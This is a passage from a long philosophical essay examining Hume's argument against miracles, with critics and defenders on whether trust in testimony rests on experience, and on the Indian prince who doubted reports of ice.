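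Millican thinks that the argument fails against a believer even on the most charitable interpretation. A Christian agrees that the dead stay dead as a law of nature, and she needs this to be a law, because otherwise the resurrection would not be a sign of anything. She believes that God suspended the law once, and no number of ordinary deaths can show that he didn't.

Hume replies near the end of the essay that a miracle does not become "a whit more probable" because the being said to have caused it is almighty, since we know how such a being acts only from our experience of the usual course of nature. This would also rule out Locke's exception for miracles that suit God's purposes. Millican finds the reply too quick. If the stars had visibly moved to spell out a verse of John's Gospel in Greek, and independent reports of it had reached England by ship from every inhabited land, it would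 be reasonable to believe that some intelligent being had done it, however regular the stars had been before. Nothing of the sort has happened. Millican thinks the real reason to reject a new miracle report is that there is no good evidence of supernatural intervention anywhere, and that miracle stories have a very poor record when someone has been able to check them. These considerations come mainly from Part II, which he thinks is the stronger half of the essay.

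The philosopher Francis Beckwith makes a narrower charge, that Hume begs the question when he dismisses the Paris cures. *Hume on the Best Attested Miracles* defends Hume against this charge, and its defence seems right. An argument begs the question if nobody in its intended audience could reasonably accept the premises without already believing the conclusion. Hume's Protestant readers rejected those cures while believing firmly in the miracles of the Bible.

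The words "any age or country" raise a further difficulty, whatever one thinks about miracles. Hume had lived in one age and visited a few countries, so he must have learned of most of the uniform experience he sets against the witnesses from the reports of other witnesses.

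## Whether trust in testimony must be earned by experience

Hume could weigh reports against the course of nature because he thought trust in both came from experience. The philosopher C. D. Broad, in *Hume's Theory of the Credibility of Miracles* (1917), illustrates the claim about reports with a man who tells us he has seen something at the other side of the town. We walk over and see it too. After enough checks like this, we believe sensible people about things we haven't checked, much as we expect one event to follow another because it always has. Philosophers now call this view reductionism about testimony. It holds that trust in reports is justified only by other evidence that reports tend to be true.

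If reductionism is false, Hume's weighing of testimony against experience is also in doubt. George Campbell, the minister to whom Hume wrote about the Jesuit, attacked it in *A Dissertation on Miracles* (1762), parts of which Earman reprints. Campbell compares Hume to a novice in arithmetic who, when asked whether seven pounds or eleven pence is more, looks only at the numbers and answers that the pence are more by four. Campbell says subtraction can't show which of two kinds of evidence is greater until someone finds a rule for converting one into the other. Bayes' theorem lets us express both kinds as probabilities, but the hearer still needs a reason to think that a witness's word makes an event more likely.

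### Campbell and Reid on trust that comes first

Campbell thought, contrary to Hume, that trust in testimony does not originate in experience. In his view, children at first believe everything people tell them, before they have any experience of whether people tell the truth. Experience then corrects this trust by teaching them to trust some people less.

Campbell's main example is a ferry that he imagines having lived near for years. He knows it has crossed the river and returned safely a thousand times. A stranger tells him, in a serious manner, that he stood on the bank and watched it sink with its passengers. Campbell thinks anyone with common sense would take this as good evidence that the boat sank, even without evidence of the stranger's honesty. By Hume's subtraction, he would have to weigh one report against two thousand safe passages and conclude that the boat had not sunk.

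Campbell says it would take more testimony to properly change the listener's mind. If a second stranger comes from the ferry and swears that the boat landed safely, the listener is in doubt, and if three more people agree with the second, he stops worrying. He would also stop worrying if people who knew the first stranger told him that the man liked to frighten travellers with invented disasters.

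The example is a good objection to subtraction, but it doesn't show that trust doesn't depend on experience. Campbell had never met this stranger, but he had met many other people, and he presumably knew that few of them make up drownings to tell passers-by. A follower of Hume can say that Campbell was relying on that experience.

Thomas Reid, who belonged to the same philosophical society in Aberdeen as Campbell, made a fuller case in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764). Hume read it in manuscript and, according to Sneath's *The Philosophy of Reid*, wrote to compliment Reid. Reid held that God had given people two instincts that fit together. The first, the principle of veracity, is a tendency to speak the truth and to use words in their usual sense. Even the greatest liars have it, Reid says, since "where they lie once, they speak truth a hundred times", and nobody lies without some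 motive. The second, the principle of credulity, is a disposition to believe what others say. It is unlimited in small children and stays fairly strong throughout life, although people learn to distrust some reports.

Reid argues that if credulity came from reasoning and experience, it would grow as they grow. Small children would then believe least readily and the people with the most experience most readily, but the opposite is true. A child who waited for evidence that adults are truthful would also never learn anything from them.

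The pattern Reid describes could also come from experience. Most of what a small child hears from his parents is true, so a child who generalised from experience would start out very trusting and become less so when he met his first lies. But a child has to understand reports before he can check them, and Reid has a better argument about this understanding. Even if a child has noticed that people have so far said "milk" when they meant milk, he still has to assume that they will go on doing so. Nobody could reassure him with a promise, because he would have to trust its words. So some reliance on speakers comes before any checking.

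Reid's account explains how trust begins, but showing that people have a right to trust is harder. People also have a natural taste for wonders, which doesn't make reports of wonders true. Reid could appeal to a benevolent creator who gave people the instincts to tell the truth and to believe others, but a reader who doubts the creator needs another reason. Reid offers one by comparing testimony with induction. Everyone expects the degree of cold that has always frozen water to freeze it tomorrow, though no one has experienced tomorrow. Reid credits Hume as the first to notice that neither knowledge nor probability can justify this expectation. Since Hume relies on induction anyway, he can hardly reject trust in testimony just because it begins as an instinct.

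Derek Brookes, in his introduction to Reid's *An Inquiry into the Human Mind on the Principles of Common Sense* (1997), describes a related argument about the senses. Anyone who tests whether perception is reliable has to use perception, and anyone who tries to prove it by argument has to trust his reasoning. If we must trust some faculty without proof, it is arbitrary to trust only one and demand proof of the others. This helps Reid's case, but testimony differs from eyesight because a hearer can sometimes check a report by looking for himself, and a speaker can have a reason to deceive him.

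### The circle in "uniform experience"

Campbell's most damaging objection is about the word "experience". He distinguishes personal experience, which people draw from events they remember, from derived experience, which they learn from others.

1. According to Hume, a hearer should trust testimony only as far as experience has shown it to be true.
2. This experience is either the hearer's own or that of people in general.
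3. He can find out what other people have experienced only through their testimony.
4. If he relies on the experience of people in general, he must therefore trust testimony before he has the evidence that is supposed to justify trusting it.
5. If he relies only on his own experience, he avoids this circle, but he has compared few reports with the facts, and on few subjects.
6. Those comparisons can't show that testimony in general tends to be true, and his own observations of nature can't show what has happened "in any age or country".

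Campbell accuses Hume of starting with personal experience, which avoids the circle, and then switching to derived experience when he needs a law of nature. The charge seems fair, since only derived experience could make the case against a resurrection as strong as Hume wants.

Richard Price, a Welsh minister who had prepared Bayes' essay for publication, drew a further conclusion in a note that Earman also reprints. He quotes William Adams, an earlier critic of Hume, who observed that our own experience "goes back but a little way" and that we get the rest from testimony. Price concludes that whatever weakens testimony weakens experience too. In his view, before we weigh experience against a report, we should subtract the part that came from reports, which is by far the greatest part. If a man has seen ten people die and heard of ten thousand other deaths, Price would let him count only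 the ten against a reported resurrection.

This goes too far, because the man can consistently trust some reports and doubt others. His neighbours had no reason to lie when they said that their grandparents had not come back to life, while the followers of a prophet may have several reasons to say that he has risen. But the man is then comparing some testimony with other testimony, and he needs to know why people report wonders. Hume discusses that in Part II of his essay, whereas the argument of Part I was supposed to hold even if the witnesses were excellent.

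Campbell also points out that testimony about the past is not uniform. Hume himself says that histories are full of miracles and prodigies, so if we know the past through histories, the record includes exceptions to the laws of nature. Hume may have good grounds for rejecting these exceptions, but the uniformity of experience can't be one of them, because experience becomes uniform only after he has rejected them.

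Another of Campbell's arguments is weaker. He says that testimony could never overcome experience if it got its authority from experience, just as water in a canal can't rise above its source, yet Hume lets testimony do this in his example of the eight days of darkness. Hume could easily reply that experience may also teach us that writers in all languages who have no contact with one another almost never agree on the same falsehood, and that this could be stronger evidence than our experience of the sun rising every day.

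### Coady, Fricker and Lackey

The Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady made much the same objection to Hume in a 1973 article, before he had read Campbell, and developed it in a 1992 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* presents it as an objection to global reductionism, the view that a hearer needs evidence that testimony in general is reliable. To check what Alice told me, I ask Bill. To find out whether Bill is honest, I ask Carly, and to find out about Carly, I must either go back to Alice and Bill or ask a fourth person. If I try to check for myself instead, I have to confirm large amounts of history, medicine and biology, which nobody has time to do.

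Lipton (1998) points out in *The Epistemology of Testimony* that people depend on others even to know their own birthdays and who their biological parents are.

Coady also argues from the nature of language, drawing on the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and Donald Davidson, according to *Against Coady on Hume on Testimony*, a defence of Hume. If Hume's claim is a discovery, people could instead have discovered that reports have no connection with the facts. But a visitor to a people whose reports had no such connection would hear "rain" as often in sunshine as in rain, and could never learn what the word meant. People can therefore communicate only if a good deal of what they say is true. The argument works well for rain, but it doesn't help much with strange reports from far away, because a community could be accurate about its own weather and talk nonsense about distant countries, and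 its language would still work perfectly well.

Hume's defenders reply that Coady has misread him. *Against Coady on Hume on Testimony* denies that Hume required each person to confirm other people's reports by his own perception. *David Hume's Reductionist Epistemology of Testimony* argues that the observations Hume had in mind give us knowledge of human nature, and that this knowledge justifies our trust. If so, the shortage of checks is much less serious, because a hearer who has learned from living with people what they are generally like doesn't need to test reports about medicine and history separately. This argument is probably the best defence of Hume's premise, but it doesn't justify the phrase "in any age or country", which is about nature and not about witnesses.

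Elizabeth Fricker gives up the general claim but keeps the demand for evidence. In *Against Gullibility* (Fricker, 1994), she considers the view that a hearer has a presumptive right to trust any speaker without evidence, unless something special counts against it. She traces a version of this view to the Nyaya school of Indian philosophy. One argument for it is that people gain knowledge from testimony even though they normally can't confirm for themselves that a speaker is trustworthy. The argument concludes that they must have a right to trust him without confirmation, since otherwise they couldn't gain this knowledge.

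Fricker argues that hearers can confirm that a speaker is trustworthy. She agrees that the prospects for showing testimony in general to be reliable "seem hopeless", because an infant acquires his language and his picture of the world by trusting people. But she thinks that a hearer needs evidence only about this speaker and this statement, a view called local reductionism. As a first approximation, she says that a speaker is trustworthy on an occasion if, were he to assert something then, it would be true. A hearer can learn this from the speaker's character and circumstances, or from a record of statements that he has checked. Fricker wants to keep this evidence separate from what the hearer already knows about the thing reported, to make clear what is happening when a trustworthy speaker says something very improbable.

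Critics have found cases that Fricker's view handles badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions three-year-olds, who have not lived long enough to assess their parents, and a traveller in a new country who asks a stranger the way to his hotel. Fricker later exempted small children. A reductionist can reply that the traveller has other evidence, such as how people usually behave when asked the way.

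The psychology of lying is a more serious problem. Michaelian's *In defence of gullibility* (2010) reviews research on how well people detect deception and concludes that hearers who monitor speakers for signs of dishonesty form beliefs no more reliably than hearers who trust blindly. Other researchers dispute this. Even if it is right, it applies mostly to judging speakers by their manner, and Fricker's hearer can also consider whether the speaker was right last time.

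A harder problem for Fricker is that much of a hearer's background knowledge also comes from other people. He may distrust a sailor's story because sailors exaggerate, but someone else probably told him that they do.

In 2008, Jennifer Lackey set out a position between Fricker's and Coady's. To argue against a general right to trust, she imagines that aliens drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, which records that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt it, but he knows nothing about aliens or their notebooks, so it would be irrational to believe it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lackey requires that the speaker actually be reliable and that the hearer have some evidence of his own, though only enough to make it not irrational to rely on the speaker.

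### The man in the valley

Suppose a man has never left a warm valley. He has checked 40 reports in his life, all from neighbours about everyday things such as goats and bridges, and 38 were true. A traveller now tells him that beyond the mountains water gets hard enough to walk on.

If the man may use only his own experience, as the non-circular version of Hume's premise requires, his forty checks tell him little about the traveller, because none of them concerned a stranger or a distant place. The 95 per cent success rate also doesn't show that the reports he checked were good evidence. If the goats come home on 19 evenings out of 20, a neighbour who says every evening that they are home, without looking, will also be right 95 per cent of the time. His report is equally likely whether they are home or not, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it provides no evidence. The man should probably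 not believe in ice, and he should be nearly as doubtful about the sea. But he also can't conclude that water is liquid everywhere, since he has seen it only in his valley.

The listener has better grounds for belief if his neighbours have taught him about human nature, because he then has some reason to think that the traveller remembers what he saw and would rather not be caught lying. But the traveller is leaving in the morning and nobody in the valley can catch him in a lie, so these grounds justify only a cautious interest in the story.

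If the man uses everyone's experience, he can add the old people's reports that the water was liquid in the winters of their youth too. These reports strengthen the case against ice in the valley, but he has to accept the old people's word to use them, so he needs a reason for refusing the traveller's.

Campbell, Reid and Coady would let the King of Siam start by believing the traveller who says that water can freeze. Whether he may go on believing depends on whether a lifetime of seeing only liquid water is a good enough reason for doubt. If it isn't, he will be right about ice, but he may also have to believe the traveller about men with tails. If it is, he has to weigh the report against his experience after all, and a presumption of trust includes no method for doing that.

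Fricker would have the man find out more about the traveller. He could ask about the part of the road to the valley that he knows, and check the answers. He could ask what the traveller hopes to gain, or repeat a question the next morning. If the traveller answers well, the man may have good evidence that the traveller is trustworthy, though he would still have to weigh it against the strangeness of ice. If he can't find out anything about the traveller, Fricker would say he should not believe the story.

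On Lackey's view, the man's ordinary knowledge of people may make it reasonable for him to rely on the traveller, though it would not be reasonable to rely on the aliens' notebook. If the traveller is also reliable, and the man's experience of water doesn't defeat the report, the man can be justified in believing in ice. He would not be justified if he had met an equally convincing liar, and he can't tell from inside the valley which he has met. So Lackey's account, even if it is right about when a belief is justified, gives him less help in deciding what to believe.

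Fricker's advice is the most useful of these, though the man can follow it only because he trusted people long before he could question them. Campbell and Reid were right about that, and also right that Hume could not treat the experience of all ages as evidence independent of testimony. But the man still has reason to consider how strange ice seems, because his daily experience of water is evidence he did not get from other people.

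Most people's evidence about most things comes from testimony rather than their own observation. A scholar who has spent his life in one library may be confident that no river runs uphill in Peru and that no king of France lived to be two hundred, but he has learned this only from reading. When he judges a report improbable because it contradicts his books, he has no observations of Peru or of French kings to judge it by. The prior improbability he assigns to the event therefore seems to rest on earlier testimony.

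## The Indian prince and the line between the strange and the impossible

A hearer who relies only on his own observations must decide whether what he has seen of water in a warm country is evidence about water in a cold one. Hume took up this question in a short paragraph that he added to his essay on miracles in 1750. He writes that an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of the effects of frost "reasoned justly". The prince naturally required very strong testimony, because the reports concerned a state of nature he did not know and events with little analogy to those he had always observed. Hume adds: "Though they were not contrary to his experience, they were not conformable to it."

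Hume evidently thought this too brief. According to Earman, he sent the printer a longer note, which arrived too late to go in its proper place. The printer put it on the last page of the new edition, with a line explaining that it was late because the author was far from the press. In later editions it is a footnote.

In the note, Hume says that no Indian could have learned from experience that water stays liquid in cold countries, because he had never been in one. Putting water in a cold country is a new experiment, whose result is always uncertain. The people of Sumatra have always seen liquid water in their own climate, so they ought to regard the freezing of their own rivers as a prodigy. But they have never seen water during a winter in Muscovy, the country around Moscow, so they "cannot reasonably be positive" about what it does there. Hume concludes that ice in Muscovy is extraordinary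 but not contrary to uniform experience "in cases where all the circumstances are the same".

The note relies on the principle that people can't prove what happens in one set of circumstances by observing what happens in another. To Sumatrans, a frozen river in Muscovy would be as strange as one in Sumatra, but only the one in Sumatra would contradict what they have seen.

Hume admits that analogy would have misled the prince. At the freezing point, he says, water passes "in a moment, from the utmost liquidity to perfect hardness", and a rational Indian would expect it to thicken gradually instead. (A pond takes longer to freeze, but its water doesn't gradually thicken either.) So the prince could reasonably guess that ice didn't exist, as long as he treated this as a guess.

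The distinction between ice in Sumatra and ice in Muscovy is part of a larger one between marvels and miracles. For Hume, a miracle breaks a law of nature, while a marvel is unlike past experience but breaks no such law, so strong testimony can establish it. In a passage from his *History of England* that Earman quotes, Hume applies this distinction by advising historians to reject the miraculous in all ordinary narratives and doubt the marvellous. When "unquestionable testimony" obliges them to accept something extraordinary, they should accept as little of it as the known facts allow. If ice is only a marvel, the prince can come to believe in it after hearing enough good witnesses, and Hume's readers can still reject reports of a resurrection.

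### Sherlock's objection and Annet's advice to go and look

Hume needed this distinction because his argument seemed to rule out true reports as well as false ones. The prince's experience that water is liquid was as uniform as anyone's experience that the dead stay dead. If uniform experience is a proof, the prince had a proof against ice, and he should have dismissed the travellers just as Hume dismisses people who report resurrections. Millican points out that reasoning this way would make scientific advance impossible, since we could never accept testimony about surprising new phenomena.

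Richard Price gave a good example in the 1760s, in the dissertation on miracles that Earman reprints. He imagined telling an ordinary man that you often amuse yourself by bottling up lightning and discharging it through your acquaintances. Experimenters with electricity were doing just this, but the man would think you were crazy or trying to fool him. Price says that if the man had read Hume, he could reply that the story contradicts uniform experience and deserves derision rather than argument.

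Bishop Sherlock had raised the difficulty about ice two decades before Hume published. Earman finds it surprising that the first edition of Hume's essay did not answer it, and he thinks a critic named Skelton prompted Hume to add an answer later. Skelton's *Ophiomaches* (1749), which Hume had read in manuscript, implicitly criticised the omission.

In Sherlock's example, the man from a hot country has seen only liquid water, but nothing he has seen shows that water can never be solid. When he concludes that it can't, he goes beyond what his senses tell him, and Sherlock calls this prejudice. Sherlock then applies the same reasoning to the resurrection, which he divides into two observations, that a man died and that he was later alive. Courts accept evidence of a death every day, and anyone who talks with a man can tell that he is alive. Neither observation takes special skill, so Sherlock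 sees no reason why witnesses could not establish both.

Sherlock is right that the witnesses need no special powers of observation. But each half of the story makes the other half doubtful. If good witnesses say that a man died on Friday and others dined with him on Sunday, most people will suspect a mistake about the death. Sherlock partly concedes this by allowing that a resurrection requires more evidence than an ordinary event.

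Peter Annet, a freethinker who answered Sherlock in a 1744 pamphlet, thought ice was a poor comparison. There are plenty of places where people can see ice, he wrote, and "He that cannot believe, may go and have sensible conviction." Nobody can check the resurrection this way.

Earman objects that this avoids the question of what to believe when we can't go and must rely on witnesses. That is true, and the king of Siam was not going to sail to Amsterdam to check. But the possibility of checking has some value even to someone who stays at home. An ambassador who invents frozen canals risks being exposed by the next traveller from Holland, a risk that someone who invents a private vision hardly faces. Annet's advice therefore gives the king a reason to trust the ambassador somewhat more.

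However, Annet also says that if he saw a stone roll uphill by itself, he would have reason to doubt his own eyes. A Sumatran with this attitude could walk across a frozen river in Moscow and still not believe that water can freeze.

### Contrary to experience or only outside it

George Campbell thought that Hume's distinction between "contrary" and "not conformable" had no meaning. In the part of his *Dissertation* that Earman reprints, he challenges the reader to find one passage in the essay where "contrary to experience" means anything more than "never experienced". Hume says that a dead man's return to life would be a miracle because nobody has observed it in any age or country, but as far as the prince could tell, nobody had observed solid water either.

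Campbell thinks ice should have seemed stranger to the prince than a resurrection. The prince had often seen living bodies become lifeless, and a resurrection only reverses that change, but he had never seen water freeze or ice melt. His position would be parallel to ours on resurrection if he had seen ice melt but had never seen water freeze. In that case, Campbell says, the report of freezing would have surprised him less.

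Campbell then uses Hume's footnote about Muscovy against him. He argues that no one alive today can have experience that a dead man could *not* rise at the command of someone whom God had commissioned to bring a revelation. Hume has never met anyone with such a commission, so the case places nature in a situation unknown to him. He is as ignorant of what would follow as the Sumatrans are of frost in Muscovy, and he can't reasonably be certain about it. Hume would presumably answer that it is contrary to experience for any man to have such a power. Campbell replies that a climate cold enough to turn water to stone was just as contrary to the prince's experience.

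Hume's principle, as he states it, gives him no defence against this clever parody. But a traveller in Muscovy can feel the cold before he knows what it does to water, whereas people usually recognise a divine commission by the miracles that accompany it. If the only sign of the special circumstance is the event it is supposed to explain, anyone can excuse any story by claiming special circumstances. A believer could point to some independent sign, such as a prophecy made long beforehand, but he would need evidence for that too.

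Price reached a similar conclusion without the parody. He says a miracle is "different from" experience rather than contrary to it. If he saw a man calm a storm with a word, all his past experience of storms would remain as it was. We learn from experience what happened on other occasions, but that alone can't show that a reported event did not happen on this one. This argument extends Hume's own distinction about ice to every miracle, and Hume has no obvious way to prevent that.

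Hume may have had another difference in mind. In the main text he compares ice with the prince's own experience, but in the footnote he writes of "uniform experience of the course of nature", which could mean everybody's experience. Ice would then not count as a miracle, since the Muscovites see it every year, while nobody anywhere sees the dead rise. This reading fits his phrase about every age and country. But it would not help the prince, who can learn what Muscovites have seen only by believing reports of the kind he is trying to assess.

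Earman adds a difficulty that would remain even if people could pool their experience without trusting one another. Our species probably arose in Africa's hot climate, so at some stage nobody had any more experience of ice than the prince did. Africa's highest mountains have ice, but the example requires only a time when nobody had climbed them. By the collective version of Hume's rule, these people had a proof against ice. If a wanderer had returned from the north and described a frozen lake, the rule would have required them to treat the story as Hume treats a report of a resurrection, and they would have been wrong.

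### Which circumstances count

Hume's best defence is the phrase about cases where all the circumstances are the same. The early Africans had never seen water in severe cold, so they had no proof about what it would do there, even if many of them pooled their observations. Earman states the rule this suggests. If people have examined enough As in circumstances C and found them all to be Bs, they may conclude that all As in circumstances C are Bs.

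It is hard to say what belongs in C. If C includes every fact about the world, down to the position of the moon, no two cases ever have the same circumstances and the rule never applies. If C includes only the relevant facts, people can learn which facts those are only by investigation. Someone who has boiled beans all his life in one valley would hardly think to list altitude among the circumstances, so he will be surprised to hear that on a high mountain the water boils and the beans stay hard.

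The prince, in effect, believed that water stays liquid whatever the temperature. That belief was false, but he could not discover this by reviewing the circumstances he thought relevant, because temperature wasn't one of them. Hume can say that the prince had no right to extend his conclusion to cold countries only because Hume already knows that cold matters.

Earman also objects that every induction goes beyond the observed circumstances in some respect. We infer from past to future, from here to elsewhere, or from one range of temperatures to another. If the prince may not reason from warm water to cold water, it is unclear why Hume may reason from the people who have died so far to those who will die next year, or from eighteenth-century Scotland to first-century Judea. Hume loses his proof against miracles if he applies the principle strictly, but if he relaxes it enough to keep that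 proof, the prince may also have a proof against ice.

We can improve the rule by requiring that the observed cases be varied as well as numerous, an improvement Earman accepts as far as it goes. The prince had seen only warm water, so ten thousand more days beside the same river would have taught him little about water in general. People have died in hot and cold countries, in bed and in battle. Their failure to come back is better evidence for a general law than the prince's observations of his river, even if he had made more of them.

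This seems the most defensible part of Hume's footnote. It explains why the prince should have been less confident in rejecting ice than Hume was in rejecting resurrection, while allowing that we can learn something about new circumstances from experience. But variety comes in degrees, and Campbell can still say that all these people, however varied, died without a prophet to call them back. Hume can reply only that nothing in the record makes him think a prophet would matter, which may be a reasonable judgment but is not a proof.

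### Certainty from a finite past

Varied observations still leave open the question of how confident a person may become from a limited number of them. The straight rule, associated with Hans Reichenbach, makes the next case certain if every case so far has agreed. Earman thinks Hume's version is bolder, because after enough uniform cases it gives a probability of 1 to the general law that there are no exceptions.

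His evidence includes a 1761 letter to Hugh Blair, in which Hume wrote that the proof against a miracle, taken alone, "implies no doubt". If a law is certain, no report can make an exception to it credible, and further inquiry is useless. If the report could have occurred only if the exception was real, then the report also had a probability of 0, and Bayes' theorem gives no answer.

Earman uses an example from physics to show why this can't be right. Physicists have observed an enormous number of protons and have never confirmed that one decayed. By the straight rule, they should be certain that protons don't decay. Yet they have spent a lot of money on experiments to detect proton decay, which would make no sense if they were certain.

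Price and Bayes had a more cautious rule. Suppose that some process has a fixed but unknown chance p of success on each trial, and that before any trials every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of n successes in a row is pⁿ, which averages to 1/(n + 1) over all the values of p. The probability of n + r successes in a row is likewise 1/(n + r + 1). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the probability that r more successes will follow n successes:

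(n + 1) / (n + r + 1)

Suppose the prince has looked at the river on 10,000 days, or about 27 years, and it has always been liquid. The probability that it will be liquid tomorrow is 10,001/10,002, so he should give about a 1 in 10,000 chance to its being frozen. The probability that it will be liquid on each of the next 10,001 days is only one half. As the number of future days increases without limit, the probability falls towards 0, so on this rule no amount of experience makes it even slightly probable that a law will hold forever. Price accepted this consequence. Earman observes with some amusement that the rule makes exceptions to apparent laws certain in the long run.

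That is too sceptical for most people, and it depends on the starting assumption. Suppose the prince instead starts with a 50% chance that water is always liquid, and spreads the other 50% equally over the values of p. After the same 10,000 days, the odds are 10,001 to 1 that water is always liquid, and the chance of ice tomorrow is about 1 in 100 million. So the same observations can support very different degrees of doubt, and the prince can't choose his starting assumption by mathematics alone. But neither calculation gives ice a probability of 0, so enough good testimony could persuade him.

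Both calculations also treat each day as another trial of the same process. A winter in Muscovy is not obviously another trial of the process that keeps a river in India liquid. If the prince applies his figure of 1 in 10,000 to Muscovy, he assumes that the cold makes no difference. Hume is right about this in his footnote, but the point doesn't help him defend a rule that produces certainty.

Hume may not have held such a rule, since he says in the same letter to Blair that a stronger proof overcomes a weaker one. If a proof from testimony can overcome a proof from experience, the proof from experience can't have given the law a probability of 1. On this reading the charge of dogmatism fails, but miracles then differ from marvels only in degree, since the probability of a miracle, however tiny, is also above zero. Earman thinks Hume would not want to accept this.

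### Mill's causes and molten metal

In his *System of Logic*, the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill tried to restore a difference in kind, an attempt Earman discusses. When Hume says that ice was not contrary to the prince's experience, Mill takes him to mean that it contradicted no law of causation the prince knew. Establishing such a law takes more than watching a lot of liquid water. The investigator has to find out what makes a difference, for example by comparing two cases that differ in only one respect. The prince had never compared warm water with very cold water, so he had no law about what cold does.

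Mill says that an alleged fact is "to be disbelieved totally" if it contradicts a causal law established by what he calls a complete induction. By this standard, the prince should have kept an open mind about ice, because ice contradicted no such law.

Mill's rule is better than counting. It explains why a long record of similar observations may prove little, and it shows that the prince should have asked what happens when water gets colder. But Earman objects that under Mill's rule, as under Hume's, investigators could never learn from a report that they had been wrong about a law. The physicists looking for proton decay have done far more than count protons, and they still do not totally disbelieve in an exception.

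Price had already given believers in miracles a further reply. When a person lifts a stone, no law of nature fails, although the stone would otherwise have stayed on the ground. Price says that an effect of a superior power need not violate a law any more than an effect of human power does. If so, a report of a miracle adds a cause, as the traveller's report adds the cold, without contradicting any causal law. Mill's rule then gives no reason to reject the report totally, and the hearer has to judge how likely it is that such a cause exists and acted in this case.

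Analogy is another way to separate ice from resurrection. Hume said that the prince could find little analogy for freezing, but Earman doubts that the prince looked very hard. In India, steam turns to water as it cools, and molten metal hardens. A prince who had watched a goldsmith cast a ring had seen a liquid become solid. Anyone who kept coconut oil had probably found it hard after a cool night. These cases would not have shown him that water freezes, but they gave him a reason to set the probability above zero and to listen when several travellers said that it does.

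Earman suggests that Hume could have used this to rescue his distinction. A law would have a probability of 1 only if nothing in experience was analogous to an exception. Testimony could then never establish a violation of such a "hard" law, but it could establish the existence of ice, or even a failure of the conservation of energy. Earman finds the idea somewhat appealing but rejects it because people can find analogies for almost anything. If metal hardening is an analogy for water freezing, then near-death experiences and catatonic states could be analogies for resurrection.

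The analogy with molten metal is better than the one with catatonia, however, because molten metal does harden as it cools, whereas a catatonic person who sits up was never dead. Cases of catatonia make it easier to believe that witnesses sometimes mistake the living for the dead, and this counts against a report of a resurrection at least as much as in its favour. Earman is still right that nobody has a rule for measuring analogies, and without one it is hard to see how a lack of analogies could justify certainty.

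### Eight days of darkness and the return of Queen Elizabeth

Near the end of his essay, Hume imagines two events and says which he would believe. In one, all authors in all languages agree that total darkness covered the earth for eight days from the first of January 1600. The tradition is still lively, and travellers returning from every country bring back identical accounts of it. Hume says philosophers should accept the darkness as certain and look for its causes.

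In the other case, Hume imagines that all the historians of England agree that Queen Elizabeth died on a certain date, that her physicians and the whole court saw her before and after her death, and that parliament proclaimed her successor. They also agree that after a month in the grave she appeared again, took back the throne and governed for three years. Hume says he would not have "the least inclination" to believe that she had come back to life. He would accept the public events but conclude that she had faked her death. It would astonish him that so wise a queen had deceived the world for so little advantage, but he thinks knavery and folly are common enough to explain almost anything.

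The two verdicts are a good test of the line between the strange and the impossible, and it is hard to find a line that produces both. Slupik (1995), in *A New Interpretation of Hume's ‘Of Miracles’*, argues that Hume never ruled out in principle that testimony could prove a miracle, but also quotes the philosopher A. E. Taylor, who could not see on what ground Hume distinguished the two cases. Although Hume offers both examples while explaining that he objects to miracles as the foundation of a religion, religion can't be the ground, because neither the darkness nor the queen's return supports one.

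Campbell thought Hume had the order backwards. The darkness would involve the earth, the sun, the moon and the stars, and violate the most regular laws anyone knew. Campbell couldn't conceive of a greater miracle. He says it would be a smaller one if all the writers of the time, or even all mankind, had caught a new kind of delirium that made them imagine the darkness. By Hume's maxim, we should reject the greater miracle, so Hume should have believed in the delirium.

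Hume's own explanation appeals to analogy. Many things in nature decay and dissolve, so an event that seems to tend towards the breakdown of nature "comes within the reach of human testimony" if that testimony is very extensive and uniform. According to the notes in Earman's edition, Hume added this sentence in the printing of 1753–54, five years after the example itself, so he seems to have reached his verdict before he had this reason for it. The reason is also rather weak, because the darkness in his example ends after eight days, and things that decay, such as stars and forests, do not usually recover like that.

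A better explanation is that a false report of the queen's return is much easier to explain than a false report of the darkness, even if both events are equally strange. To fake her death, the queen would need the help of her physicians and some courtiers, and perhaps a sealed coffin. Later historians could then all repeat the story honestly. To fake the darkness, somebody would have to deceive people in China, Peru and France about whether the sun had risen that week.

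This explanation supports both of Hume's verdicts, but not his certainty about the second. He says that the queen's death "neither was, nor possibly could be real". Suppose her surgeons had removed her heart in front of several hostile ambassadors, who all wrote home about it independently and later recognised the woman on the throne as the queen. A sensible person might still suspect a double. But each of these details would make fraud harder, so each should make him slightly more inclined to believe the report. Hume rules this out when he says that the death could not "possibly" be real.

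Hume also asks philosophers to look for the causes of the darkness. He treats it as the prince should eventually treat ice, as a sign of something in nature not yet understood. He never considers treating the queen's reported return this way, though a physician might want to know whether people can lie for a month in a state that looks like death. Whether an event counts as a violation of a law or as an unfamiliar part of nature seems to depend partly on whether the hearer has already decided to believe it.

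### If marvels and miracles differ only in degree

If Hume gave up the line between the strange and the impossible, he could no longer answer the witnesses at the tomb in Paris by citing "the absolute impossibility" of what they reported. He would have to explain how so many respectable people came to be wrong, as he does with Elizabeth, and sometimes he might have no good explanation.

He would still keep much of his argument. A hearer may require far better testimony for a resurrection than for a frozen river, because the experience against it is more varied and the analogies for it are worse. The prince may doubt the first traveller, ask a second about the cold, think about the goldsmith and come to believe in ice without having been foolish at any stage. Price blamed the king of Siam for forgetting that different circumstances may produce different results. That criticism is fair because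 the king was sure, but it doesn't apply to a prince who was only waiting for more evidence.

Some atheists and theists would refuse to put miracles on this scale. As Millican explains, many atheists think a violation of a law of nature is physically impossible rather than just very improbable. Many theists think a miracle is not especially improbable, because God may have had a purpose in performing it. Neither side can settle that disagreement by calling the event a miracle, and both still have to ask how good the witnesses are.

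Price went further and thought that before anyone had observed magnets, electricity or comets, they were less probable than miracles are now. This is hard to accept as a reason for believing in miracles, because people came to believe in magnets largely by handling them. Annet's advice is useful here after all, since people who doubt a real but unfamiliar part of nature can usually go and see it eventually, and the number of witnesses grows. A hearer who must decide today doesn't have those later witnesses. He has only a strange report from someone who seems honest, and he must judge how much its strangeness should reduce his trust in the report. Hume thought that the more unusual the event, the greater the reduction should be, while Price thought that in many cases there should be none.

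## When the improbability of an event counts against a report of it

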